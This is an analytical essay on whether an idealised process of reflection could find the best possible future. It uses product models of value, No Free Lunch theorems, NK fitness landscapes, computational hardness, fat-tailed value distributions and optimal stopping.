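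Supporters of the search objection can accept the 99% figure for a choice between two known options. They should deny it for a choice such as what kind of minds to create, where nobody can list the options in advance. A process can't choose the best option if nobody has proposed it. Suppose that the options can be listed for nineteen of the twenty choices, but that the best option for the last has only a 5% chance of being proposed. The chance that the process gets all twenty right then falls from 82% to about 4%, however wise the people in charge are. This would matter little if the best option they did consider were nearly as good.

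Careful reasoning can also lead a society consistently in the wrong direction. Cotton-Barratt warns that the world could end up under a reflective dictatorship that misses what is valuable. He worries more about leaving something essential out of a process at the start than about including too much, since good reflection can later discard whatever turns out not to matter.

### When small shortfalls accumulate

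So far we have counted each choice as right or wrong. But a process might get every choice nearly right and still lose much of the value. In the product model, a process that scores *s* on each of *N* factors reaches a future worth *s*<sup>*N*</sup>. To keep half the value, it has to score at least (1/2)<sup>1/*N*</sup> on each factor.

| Number of factors | Score needed on each factor to keep half the value | Value if every factor scores 0.97 |
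|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.966 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.05 |

With a hundred factors, a process could come within 3% of the ideal on every one and still lose 95% of the value. A society that did this would have made no serious mistake that anyone could point to. An idealised process might well end this way if its errors were small but never zero.

These figures compare the result with a perfect score of 1. When nobody aims at the best outcomes, the best feasible future with five factors is worth only 0.64, so a score of 0.80 on each factor would be enough to reach half of that. But if more than one future in ten thousand contained a process that came close to a perfect score, the best feasible future would be worth close to 1, and the stricter requirements would apply.

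The same worry came up in replies to *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum post in which MacAskill and Moorhouse summarised the case for a narrow target (MacAskill and finm, 2025; finm is Moorhouse's username). Carl Shulman replied that if value is a product of many fragile factors, people will still get many of them wrong after any attempt to improve the future, so they might raise its value tenfold and only get from 10<sup>−10</sup> to 10<sup>−9</sup> of the optimum. MacAskill agreed that this would be true with a hundred factors, but thought it might not be with five.

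It is hard to say how many factors there are. Moorhouse and MacAskill list about a dozen issues and expect that the list is far from complete. The number also depends on how finely we divide the factors, which makes no difference to how good the future is. If a factor that scores 0.97 turns out to have two parts, each part might score about 0.985, and the product would be the same. A longer list is therefore bad news only if it includes losses that nobody had counted. The product depends mainly on the sum of the shortfalls, meaning the amounts by which the scores fall below 1. As a rule of thumb, a process whose shortfalls are all small keeps at least half the value if they add up to less than about 0.69.

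Shortfalls accumulate in this way if each one reduces the value of everything else, they have separate causes, and nobody corrects them. If a shortfall affects only its own part of the future, the loss stays small. For example, a civilisation with a hundred independent regions, each worth 97% of what it could be, is also worth 97% overall, rather than the roughly 5% it would be worth if the shortfalls multiplied.

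Shortfalls also do less damage on average when they have a common cause. In a reply to Shulman, Moorhouse cites a result from another essay in the series that making the factors more correlated can greatly raise the expected value of the future without raising the average of any factor. If the five factors in the toy model always took the same value, the average future would be worth about 0.17 instead of 0.03. About 13% of futures would be mostly-great instead of 0.6%, although the best feasible future would be worth nearly 1. A competent process could produce this correlation, because the same people would apply the same care to every issue. But any bias they all shared would also affect every issue, so some futures would go badly on all the factors at once.

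Correction makes the biggest difference. Suppose a process scores 0.97 on each of a hundred factors, then reviews them all and halves every remaining shortfall. The value of the future rises from 0.05 to 0.22. A second review raises it to 0.47, and a third to 0.69. People with centuries available could easily carry out three reviews, since each one has to find only half of what the last one missed.

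But people can halve a shortfall only if they can find an improvement. If a policy made digital minds slightly less happy than a known alternative would, people could discover this by studying those minds, and could correct it as long as the policy was still reversible. They could not improve a policy if every known alternative were worse and nobody had thought of the better one. If the factor already scored 0.97, the future would lose only 3% of its value to such a gap. If it scored 0.03, closing the gap could make the future more than thirty times better, but further reviews of the known options would not help.

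## What would make the best futures hard to find by deliberate search?

Suppose the people running an idealised process can list every option and always tell which of two futures is better. They might still fail to find the best future, because their choices can combine in so many ways. Imagine that the future depends on 300 yes-or-no choices, such as whether digital minds can vote and whether people may edit their own preferences. There are 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. How hard it is to find the best one depends on how the choices affect one another.

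If value is separable, each choice contributes to it independently of the others, so the process can start from any combination, change one choice, keep the better version, and move on to the next. After 300 comparisons it has found the best combination. Even if each comparison took a century of trials, all 300 would take 30,000 years, and some proposals for the long reflection allow up to a million years.

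At the other extreme, the value of each combination is unrelated to the value of any other. Someone who had examined a billion combinations would still know nothing about the value of the next one, so the only way to find the best is to check them one by one. A process that examined a trillion trillion combinations every second for a million years would cover less than one in 10<sup>52</sup> of them.

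Even in this extreme case, finding a very good combination is much easier than finding the best. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, point out that we can calculate the average length of such a search. If *g* of *M* combinations are good enough, the search examines (*M* + 1)/(*g* + 1) combinations on average. Finding one in the top one in a million therefore means examining about a million combinations, whether there are 300 choices or 3,000. How much value the process loses by stopping there depends on how much better the best combinations are.

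### No free lunch

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) considers a finite set of options, each with one of a finite number of possible values. A search method chooses which option to examine next using only the options it has already examined and their values. The paper proves that all methods perform equally well after the same number of examinations, if we average over every possible way of assigning values to options. On this average, a method that always moves towards better options does no better than one that moves towards worse ones, although one method can still outperform another for a particular assignment of values.

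Suppose, for example, that there are three futures, each either good or bad, which gives eight possible assignments. A method that examines two futures will find the first one good in four of the assignments. In two of the other four, the second future it examines will be good, whichever one it picks. So every such method finds a good future in six of the eight assignments.

The theorem holds because the average treats all the assignments alike, though Wolpert and Macready show that it also holds for some unequal probabilities. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, discuss a sharper version for the case where only some assignments are possible and those are equally likely. Methods then perform equally well exactly when shuffling the values of a possible assignment among the options always gives another possible assignment. By their formula,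 only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of assignments in the example meet this condition. With eight futures, fewer than one set in 10<sup>74</sup> does.

These counts prove little on their own, because futures don't get their values at random. Igel and Toussaint have a better argument, based on neighbouring options. If a small change to an option can never take its value from the worst to the best, then some reshufflings of values among options are impossible and the theorem does not apply. This is surely true of futures, since moving one pebble does not turn the best future into the worst.

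But the process still needs a search method that works. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that the theorem was never an argument for treating all problems as equally likely. He also warns that knowing real problems have some structure isn't enough to choose a method. A method performs well when it suits the problems it is used on, so the searchers have to know what the structure is and use it.

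An idealised process would know a good deal about the structure of the search problem because, under the search objection, it already has the right values. If only the quality of experience matters, the process can ignore every choice that makes no difference to anyone's experience. It can also reject whole classes of futures by working out a limit on how good any member could be. Wolpert and Macready exclude one technique of this kind, called branch and bound, because it uses information about partly completed solutions. Their theorem is about searchers who learn only the values of the options they examine, so it gives the search objection very little support.

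### Choices that interact

Real choices probably fall between these two extremes. Giving digital minds the vote might be good if they share human values and disastrous if they don't, but the rules on editing preferences might matter in much the same way whoever votes.

The NK model lets us vary how much choices interact. According to *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025), Kauffman, Levin and Weinberger proposed it in the late 1980s to study how species evolve. *N* is the number of genes, or in our case choices, and *K* is the number of other choices that each one interacts with. Each choice's contribution to the total value depends on how that choice and the *K* others it interacts with are set. There are 2<sup>*K*+1</sup> ways to set them, and the model draws a random contribution for each.

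When *K* is 0, value is separable, and *Models of Extinction* explains that one can reach the best combination from any starting point by single changes that each increase the total. When *K* is *N* − 1, changing any one choice gives every contribution a new random number, so neighbouring combinations have unrelated values.

A combination that no single change would improve is a local optimum. A society that reformed one policy at a time would stop there, even if changing five policies together would produce something much better. *Evolutionary accessibility of modular fitness landscapes* (2013) gives a simple way to count local optima when the values of different combinations are unrelated. With *N* yes-or-no choices, each combination has *N* neighbours that differ from it by one choice. The combination and its neighbours are all equally likely to be the best of the group, so each combination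 has a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of being a local optimum. The expected number of local optima is therefore 2<sup>*N*</sup>/(*N* + 1), or about 50,000 for 20 choices.

With 300 choices, only one combination in 301 would be a local optimum, but that is still more than 10<sup>87</sup> combinations. A society that improved its choices one at a time would also get stuck quickly. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* reports Kauffman's result that the average number of improvements before this kind of search gets stuck is proportional to log<sub>2</sub> *N*, and log<sub>2</sub> *N* is about 8 for 300 choices.

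But the best combination is not always hard to find when there are many local optima. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) examines a version of the model in which the choices form separate blocks. Each choice interacts with every other choice in its block and with none outside it. A combination is a local optimum exactly when every block is at one of its own local optima, so the total number of local optima is the product of the numbers for each block. The table applies this to 20 choices. The last column shows how many block settings a process would have to examine if it knew the blocks and could judge each one separately.

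| Choices in each block | Expected local optima | Block settings to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 18 | 40 |
| 5 | 809 | 128 |
| 10 | 8,666 | 2,048 |
| 20 | 49,932 | 1,048,576 |

With blocks of five choices, someone who changes one choice at a time faces about 800 local optima. But each block has only 32 settings, so a process that tested each of the four blocks separately would find the best combination after examining 128 settings. It would first have to learn which choices interact. With 300 choices, it could start by testing all 44,850 pairs to see whether changing one choice alters the effect of the other.

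In the general NK model, the groups of interacting choices overlap, so a process can't optimise them one at a time, though it could still learn a lot about them. If there are 300 choices and each interacts with five others, 300 × 64 = 19,200 numbers determine all the contributions. Someone who knew those numbers could calculate the value of any of the 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> combinations without trying it. The remaining problem would be to calculate which combination has the highest total.

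The loss from getting stuck at a local optimum also varies. *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes* (2016) uses an example with 16 choices, each interacting with five others. It has 296 local optima, including the best combination. The other 295 are worth 81% of the best on average, compared with 60% for all combinations. These percentages depend on what counts as zero. If an average combination were worth zero, those 295 would average only about 53% of the best.

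Improving one choice at a time works less well when many choices all interact with one another. According to *Models of Extinction*, the local optima, where no single change brings further improvement, typically get lower as the number of such choices grows, until they are little better than average. Kauffman calls this the "complexity catastrophe". However, *Chaos, concentration, and multiple valleys* (2008) shows that when there are many choices (large *N*) and each interacts with many others (large *K*), many combinations come close to the best and are far apart from one another. If futures are like this, a process need not find one particular future, because several very different ones would be almost as good.

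### How close can an efficient method get?

Even with complete knowledge of how its choices interact, the process may be unable to find the best combination because the calculation would take too long. In the NK model, this problem is NP-hard once each choice can interact with any two others.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which we can check a proposed solution efficiently, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would yield an efficient method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found an efficient method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists, but nobody has proved this.

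The search objection concerns futures that fall far short of the best, so it matters how close to the best an efficient method can get. This varies greatly among three well-known NP-hard problems.

The Max-Cut problem is to divide people into two groups so that as many pairs of enemies as possible end up in different groups. Tossing a coin for each person separates half of these pairs on average. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson published an efficient randomised method that guarantees an average of at least about 88% of the maximum.

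In the satisfiability problem with three literals per clause, each condition specifies an answer for three different yes-or-no choices and is met if at least one choice matches. Random choices miss all three answers with probability 1/8, so they meet 7/8 of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any higher fraction is NP-hard, even when some combination of choices meets every condition.

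The clique problem is to find the largest group of people in a network who all know each other. Even a rough approximation is NP-hard, so unless every problem in NP has an efficient solution, no efficient method can guarantee finding such a group even a thousandth as large as the largest.

If choosing a future were like Max-Cut, the objection would fail, because a search could find a future worth 88% of the best, which is just short of near-best and well within the mostly-great range. But Max-Cut is a poor model for anyone who accepts that mostly-great futures are a narrow target. Good results are common in Max-Cut and satisfiability, where choosing by coin toss gets half and 7/8 of the maximum respectively. They are rare in Moorhouse and MacAskill's product model.

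The clique problem is a closer match, because two people who don't know each other spoil a group, as one flaw might spoil a future. But one flaw can also spoil a future in the product model, which is as easy to search as the lock that clicks. The search is hard only if which option is better for one choice depends on many other choices.

NP-hardness also doesn't show that a single decision is hard. If a problem is NP-hard, there is probably no efficient method that works in every case, but many cases may be easy. For example, the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a list of cities) is NP-hard, but Wolpert credits thousands of person-years of research with producing methods suited to the versions that interest researchers.

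Even the clique problem is easier in a typical case. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair of people know each other. If the network is big enough, someone who keeps adding anyone who knows everybody already in the group will usually end up with a group about half the size of the largest one in which everyone knows each other.

NP-hardness also concerns how quickly the work grows as problems get larger, whereas humanity has only one future to choose. It is therefore evidence, but not proof, that interactions would prevent a process that knew all the relevant facts from finding the best futures.

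### Finding one good thing and copying it

On some moral views, the number of galaxies makes almost no difference to how hard it is to find the best futures, even though there are vastly more ways to arrange 20 billion galaxies than to arrange one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view linear if it holds that the greatest achievable value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation controls. On a linear view, value is separable at large enough scales, so what happens in one galaxy makes no difference to how much another contributes. Some arrangement of resources must then produce the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill say this arrangement might be as large as a planet that lasts for an epoch, or as small as a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

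This is part of their case for a narrow target, but the same premises also mean that the search takes much less effort, because a civilisation needs to find the best arrangement only once and can then copy it.

For example, suppose a future has a thousand regions and that 20 interacting yes-or-no choices determine how good each region is. The whole future involves 20,000 choices. But if value is separable across regions, the process only has to examine the combinations for a single region, about a million, and can then use the best one everywhere.

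A civilisation could also devote a lot of resources to the search while giving up little value. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. If a civilisation used one of them only for research, and created nothing else of value there, it would lose one 20-billionth of the total. If it used a thousand, it would lose one 20-millionth. This assumes that the civilisation can wait for the results before using the other galaxies, or can change how it uses them when the results arrive.

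The argument also applies to the view that the value of the universe as a whole has an upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the universe is probably so large that humanity can change its total value only slightly, and over such a small range this view is almost the same as a linear one. Copying would therefore work about as well on either view.

Deliberate search would help less if there were a low limit on the value that humanity itself could add, and if goods and bads had separate limits. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that, on such a view, a single star system's worth of bad things could keep a civilisation spanning every reachable galaxy from being mostly-great. The civilisation might easily find good things to create, but it would also have to keep bad things out almost everywhere, which is more a problem of control than of search.

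Copying an arrangement also does not help to find it. If 300 choices determine how good the arrangement is, and they all interact, one galaxy's worth of research will not find the best version. The search objection could therefore still hold on a linear view, but it would have to be about the design of a single unit.

### If variety matters

Many people dislike the idea of a universe filled with copies of one thing. MacAskill bases a theory on this dislike in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that came out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. He compares two worlds of the same size. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, and hardly any two lives are alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better, though most theories of population ethics rank Homogeneity higher because it has higher total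 and average wellbeing and no inequality.

On the Saturation View, we can picture the possible types of experience as points on a dark colour wheel. A good experience lights up its own point and the area around it. Each further good experience in the same area adds less brightness, up to a limit. The value of a world is the total brightness of the wheel, minus a matching total for bad experiences. In a toy version with nine types, any number of copies of one type is worth less than 6, while a varied population can approach 9.

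MacAskill thinks each type should light only a tiny part of the wheel in the full theory. He says that, intuitively, it would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience to come close to the limit.

This weakens the case for finding one thing and copying it, but only at a large scale. The first copies are worth almost as much as the original. MacAskill suggests it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to the limit on the value of one type. A small civilisation could therefore keep copying for a long time. But one that spread across billions of galaxies and made only one kind of thing might lose nearly all the value it could have had.

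The process would then have to find an enormous number of good forms, but this would be far easier than searching 2<sup>300</sup> unrelated combinations. On the Saturation View, the values of two populations still add together if they light up areas of the wheel that don't overlap. The process can therefore search each part of the wheel separately, and the total work grows only in proportion to the number of parts. A trillion trillion forms shared among 20 billion galaxies comes to 50 trillion for each galaxy, and each galaxy could start creating a form as soon as somebody discovered it.

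An incomplete search might also do less damage on the Saturation View. If every part of the wheel has the same limit, a civilisation that found excellent forms for 90% of it would lose about a tenth of the possible value. On a linear view, a civilisation that missed the single best arrangement could lose far more if nothing else came close to it. But the Saturation View allows some parts of the wheel to have higher limits than others, and missing one of those would be a greater loss.

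A deliberate search could miss most of the possible value if nobody had imagined most of the possible kinds of mind. In *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill accepts that his theory makes a near-best future a very narrow target. Even if every life were joyful and the lives were highly diverse, they might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if they were all inspired by human life and none resembled an AI or an alien.

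A society that accepted the Saturation View would at least know to look for unfamiliar minds. It could often tell that a proposed mind was unlike any existing one before it knew how good that mind's life would be. This would give it some guidance about where to search next, which a society looking for a single best experience might lack.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to the idea of a map of possible experiences. It argues that people learn what is worth caring about by living their own lives, and that no planner can gather this knowledge in advance. If so, a process might have to let people live in a new way for generations before anyone could judge that way of living. This delay for each examination would make little difference to a search that needs 300 comparisons, but it would greatly reduce what a process could do if many choices interacted.

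The search would be hardest if value depended on the pattern of the entire future, so that nobody could tell how good one galaxy was without knowing about all the others. The process then could not divide the problem into parts, or repeat one part's solution in the others.

A milder kind of dependence still allows copying. One commenter on MacAskill's reply suggests that relationships might be part of a good life and might require people who differ from each other. A universe full of copies of one person would then be poor, but a civilisation could instead copy an improved version of the whole Earth, which the commenter finds much less objectionable. Searching for the best planet to copy would be harder than searching for the best individual experience, because a planet involves many more choices, and each extra choice that interacts with all the others doubles the number of combinations.

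### What a bigger search could do

Advanced AI would probably make reflection much easier. Forethought expects each person will be able to run billions of reflection processes, each simulating what that person would think after millions of years. These processes could have different starting points and reflect in different ways. Idealised processes might therefore search far more than a group of human philosophers could in the same time.

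More searching power would make little difference if each combination's value were unrelated to the others'. One person who examined a combination every second for a million years could cover every combination of 44 yes-or-no choices. Eight billion people, each running a billion processes at that rate for a simulated million years, could cover every combination of 107. That is eight billion billion times as much work for only 63 more choices. Using all 20 billion galaxies instead of one would add another 34.

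Being able to run many processes of reflection at once would make much more difference in intermediate cases. Suppose the 300 choices form six separate blocks of 50. One person examining a setting every second would need about 36 million years to go through a single block, which is too long for even a very long reflection. A billion processes working together at the same rate would finish a block in 13 days, and all six in under three months. But if there were three blocks of 100 choices, the same billion processes would need about 40 trillion years for each block.

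An idealised process might therefore be able to find the best future if the choices interact in groups of 50, but not if they interact in groups of 100. Nobody knows how large the groups are, and nobody working on idealised processes seems to have tried to estimate their size. A supporter of the search objection would need some reason to think that the groups are large, and that the process could not get close to the best future without examining most of the combinations.

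AI might also help by improving people's understanding of the problem. Forethought thinks it very likely that AI systems will reason about ethics better than any human can and produce arguments that people might never think of. Suppose one of those arguments showed that each block of 100 choices was two independent blocks of 50. The number of settings to examine would fall by a factor of more than 500 trillion, and a search that would have taken trillions of years could take a few months.

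## How much is lost if the search stops short of the best?

A block of 100 interacting yes-or-no choices has about 10<sup>30</sup> settings. A billion processes, each examining one setting per second, could examine 10<sup>15</sup> of them in 12 days. The chance that the best setting is among those is one in 10<sup>15</sup>, so the search has almost certainly missed it. How far short the search falls depends on how much better the best of 10<sup>30</sup> settings is than the best of 10<sup>15</sup>, which depends on how value is distributed among the settings.

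### The best of many random draws

Suppose that the value of each setting is an independent random draw from some distribution. Jones (2022) shows in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that after a large number of draws *K*, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is roughly 1/*K*. Luck can make this chance a few times higher or lower, but the shape of the distribution makes no difference, provided it is continuous. The best of *K* draws is therefore usually close to the value that one draw in *K* exceeds. The table gives these values for five distributions.

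| Distribution of value | Best of 10<sup>15</sup> draws | Best of 10<sup>30</sup> draws | First as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | just under 1 | just under 1 | almost 1 |
| Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | 7.9 | 11.5 | 0.69 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 34.5 | 69.1 | 0.50 |
| Lognormal with log standard deviation 1 | 2,800 | 95,000 | 0.03 |
| Pareto with exponent 2 | 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |

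A uniform distribution has a maximum, and values just below it are as common as any others. Even a short search gets close to that maximum, so a longer one can add very little.

In a normal distribution, extreme values become rare at an accelerating rate, so making the search 10<sup>15</sup> times as long raises the best find by only about 3.5 standard deviations. The shorter search gets 69% of the value of the longer one when value is measured from the mean. If the average setting were worth ten standard deviations more than extinction, the shorter search would get 84% when value is measured from extinction.

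With an exponential distribution, every tenfold increase in the number of draws adds the same amount to the value of the best draw, about 2.3 times the mean. Thirty such increases add twice as much as fifteen, which is why the share is one half. Jones uses this case to model invention. If inventors can include or leave out each of *N* ingredients, there are 2<sup>*N*</sup> recipes, and the value of the best one grows in proportion to *N*.

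In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of value is normal, so the extra 3.5 standard deviations multiply the value of the best find by about 34 instead of adding to it. The Pareto distribution in the table is more extreme still. The chance that a draw exceeds *x* is 1/*x*<sup>2</sup>, so doubling the value of the best find always takes four times as many draws. The longer search finds something about thirty million times better.

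The search is equally likely to miss the best setting in all five cases, but the loss is negligible in the first, moderate in the second, and nearly total in the last.

Random sampling is the worst case for a competent searcher, because it ignores what earlier draws revealed and is available even to a process that understands nothing. A process that understood how its choices interact could do much better.

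Even blind sampling can do surprisingly well in the toy model that Moorhouse and MacAskill use to argue for a narrow target. With ten independent factors, only about one random future in 270 million has at least half of the highest possible value. But 10<sup>15</sup> random draws would include nearly four million of these futures, and the best draw would be worth about 0.87 of the maximum. With fifty factors, the best of 10<sup>15</sup> draws would be worth only about four millionths of the maximum. Blind search can therefore lose a lot of value in this model, but only with many more factors than it takes to make the target narrow.

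The table also compares the search with the best of all 10<sup>30</sup> settings, which is a higher standard than the best feasible future. In the example where an idealised process arises in 1% of futures and always beats the alternatives, the best feasible future is a run of that process that only one run in a hundred would beat. If each run makes 10<sup>15</sup> independent draws, a typical run achieves 0.89 of that future's value with the exponential distribution, 0.60 with the lognormal and 0.12 with the Pareto. In the lognormal case, a process could therefore find something worth 3% of the best setting and still reach a mostly-great future. A typical run falls far short of both standards only with the Pareto distribution.

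### Is value fat-tailed?

The lognormal and Pareto distributions are fat-tailed, meaning that a few extreme cases are many times larger than the typical one. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the value that different uses of resources would produce per unit of resources is probably fat-tailed too. They point out that wealth, city sizes, the popularity of creative works and citations of scientific papers all have fat-tailed distributions, and they think the benefits per dollar of consumer goods and of global health programmes do as well.

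Some of these analogies are weak because we know what produces their fat tails, and it has no obvious counterpart here. Jones notes that economists can derive the Pareto distributions of city sizes, firm sizes, incomes and wealth from processes of growth. A fortune earns returns that make it larger, so it then earns more, but a blissful experience does not become more blissful in this way. Global health is a closer analogy because it compares different uses of the same money, but it concerns ways of helping people rather than what is good in itself.

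Invention is perhaps the closest analogy to a search for good futures, and Jones's evidence there favours thin tails. In an earlier model by Samuel Kortum, inventors draw ideas from a Pareto distribution, so each new best idea is a large improvement on the last, and a constant number of valuable ideas per year sustains steady economic growth. If the tail is thin, improvements are proportionally smaller, and steady growth requires a growing number of them each year. Jones finds that annual numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have risen substantially, as the thin-tailed model predicts. Patent counts only roughly measure valuable ideas, and productivity is not moral value, but anyone who relies on analogies with wealth and citations should give this one some weight too.

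Good options can also be rare without the distribution having a fat tail. The economist George Akerlof reportedly said that most combinations of ideas are like chicken ice cream. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a collected edition of the essays, suggests that the vast majority of possible uses of resources have essentially no value. Suppose that 999 settings in every thousand are worthless and that the value of the rest is exponentially distributed. The best of 10<sup>15</sup> draws is then worth 44% of the best of 10<sup>30</sup>, compared with 50% without the worthless settings. If only one setting in 10<sup>14</sup> has any value, it is worth less than a tenth, because the shorter search finds only about ten settings with any value.

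Moorhouse and MacAskill's most direct evidence comes from people's reports of intense experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the trade, but think the remarks show how much better the best experiences are than ordinary ones. They also cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

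Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) report that survey in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*. They ran it in 2019 on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid each respondent $1.75. They discarded 13 of the 110 responses as probably coming from bots or people who had not taken the questions seriously. The other 97 people described their most pleasurable and most painful experiences, scored them from 0 to 10, and estimated how many times more intense the top experience was than the second. The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain. Among the 77 clearest answers to each question, the middle half ranged from 1.5 to 3.5 for pleasure and from 1.5 to 5 for pain. They left out answers of 100 or more, although these would have helped their case.

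If people's experiences were independent draws from a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the top experience would typically be about 1.4 times as intense as the second. A typical ratio of 2 requires exponent 1, for which the middle half of answers would run from about 1.3 to 4, quite close to what people reported. But this distribution has an infinite average, and no human brain can produce experiences of unlimited intensity, so the pattern must stop somewhere, though we can't tell from the survey where.

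It is also unclear whether the respondents meant "twice as intense" literally. On a scale from 0 to 10, they gave their most intense pleasure an average score of 9.3 and their second most intense 8.4, a ratio of only about 1.1. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think people use most of the scale evenly but squeeze a wide range of extreme experiences into the top. Alternatively, people may exaggerate when asked how many times more intense one experience was than another. They acknowledge this worry and suggest using a larger survey to test how prone respondents are to hyperbole.

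Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also ran simulations, which fitted the answers better when experiences came from a lognormal distribution than from a normal one. But they tried only these two distributions. They rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison tests the shape of the spread, not its size.

*Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2019), an earlier essay on the same survey, adds other kinds of evidence. It cites Justin Schmidt, who rated the stings of over 80 insect species on a four-point scale. Schmidt says that ten honey bee stings equal one harvester ant sting, and ten harvester ant stings equal one bullet ant sting. This is striking, but it is one man's judgement and concerns only pain.

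None of this is strong evidence about future minds. The survey was about intensity, but the search objection is about value per unit of resources, and more intense experiences might take more resources to produce. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that Russell and Dostoevsky had very similar brains, so other kinds of mind might have far better experiences than either. That is plausible, but a higher maximum doesn't imply that the distribution of value has a fatter tail. If value were uniformly distributed between 0 and a million, a blind search would still come very close to the maximum.

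We also have too little data to know what happens at the extremes. The lognormal distribution in the table and the Pareto distribution look much alike to someone who can recall a thousand experiences. One draw in a thousand exceeds 22 under the lognormal and 32 under the Pareto. The value exceeded by one draw in 10<sup>30</sup> is ten billion times larger under the Pareto than under the lognormal. Even a much better survey of human beings could not show which distribution to expect from a search through 10<sup>30</sup> designs for minds.

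Moorhouse and MacAskill argue, without needing such data, that if we are merely uncertain whether the distribution is fat-tailed, our expected distribution is itself fat-tailed, because it averages over the possibilities. They regard this part of their case as fairly robust.

The argument is sound, but it is not enough to support the search objection. If the exponential and Pareto distributions in the table are equally likely, the shorter search gets on average about 3 parts in 100 million of what the longer one gets, because the Pareto case contributes nearly all the value. But there is still a 50% chance that the distribution is exponential, in which case the shorter search gets half as much as the longer one. Uncertainty about the tail is therefore a good reason to think a great deal could be at stake in searching further, but it does not make it likely that the search will fall far short.

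### If value has a limit

Missing the best arrangement matters much less if value has a low upper limit because, as Moorhouse and MacAskill put it, scale can compensate for an inefficient use of resources. Suppose that *x* common-sense utopias, each around its own star, are together worth *x*/(1 + *x*) of the limit. One is worth half the limit, and a civilisation that built one around each of 10<sup>22</sup> stars would miss the limit by only one part in 10<sup>22</sup>. Failing to discover an arrangement thirty million times better would then hardly matter.

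But they argue that on most views with an upper limit on value, a future close to the best is still hard to achieve. A limit on the value of the universe as a whole makes almost no difference in practice, and neither does a very high limit on humanity's own contribution. With either limit, using resources inefficiently still means a large loss.

If the limit is low and applies only to humanity's contribution, the result depends on how the view treats bad things. If goods and bads have separate limits, one star system's worth of bads could prevent a mostly-great future. Even less would be enough if bads counted for more than goods or had no limit.

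Alternatively, the limit might apply to the value that remains after subtracting the bads from the goods. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that a mostly-great future would then be easy to reach, but they find this view implausible. If a million galaxies of goods were exactly cancelled out by a million galaxies of bads, the future would be worth no more than extinction, yet adding a single common-sense utopia around one star could make it mostly-great.

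They also object that any view that limits only the difference humanity makes can prefer one gamble to another even when the second is at least as likely to reach every level of total value. Their other objection is that if a view sets no limit, or only a very distant one, on how bad things can get, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a near-best one, so the view might favour extinction.

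This case is stronger against easy utopias than for the search objection. With separate limits, a better kind of good would not help, since the civilisation is already close to the limit on goods. Failing to find the best goods loses a lot only if value keeps growing roughly in proportion to how much good there is. Moorhouse and MacAskill give reasons to take views of this kind seriously, but anyone who accepts a low limit can reject the search objection even if the distribution of value has a very fat tail.

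Many people will be unsure which kind of view is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who divides their confidence equally among three views, on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The simple average is about 0.53, just enough for a mostly-great future, but it assumes that the difference between extinction and a best feasible future matters equally on every view.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think this assumption has an absurd consequence. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On the unlimited view, a best feasible future would then be over a billion times better than anyone had believed. To keep that future's value at 1, someone using the simple average would have to give the unlimited view less than a billionth of its former weight in a choice between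 familiar options. The methods they find more plausible give unlimited views more influence over choices among futures better than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no firm conclusion, because values are hard to compare across moral theories. But if those methods are right, even someone who thinks value probably has a low limit might have reason to care a good deal about what a short search would miss.

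### When to stop looking

A process that can't examine everything has to decide when to stop. Suppose that each draw costs *c*, in the same units as value, and that the best option so far is worth *z*. Another draw might be worse, in which case the process keeps what it has, or it might be better. The expected gain is the total area under the tail above *z*:

expected gain = ∫<sub>*z*</sub><sup>∞</sup> Pr(value > *x*) d*x*

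The process should continue only while the expected gain from another draw is greater than *c*. This gain is e<sup>−*z*</sup> for the exponential distribution with mean 1, and 1/*z* for the Pareto distribution with exponent 2. If *c* is one millionth of a unit, the process should stop when it finds an option worth about 14 in the exponential case, but should hold out for one worth a million in the Pareto case.

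The search lasts much longer in the Pareto case. With the exponential distribution, the search takes about a million draws on average, which together subtract one unit from the value gained, and ends with an option worth about 15. With the Pareto distribution, it takes about a trillion draws, which subtract a million units, and ends with an option worth two million on average. Fat tails increase the loss from stopping, but they also make a longer search worthwhile.

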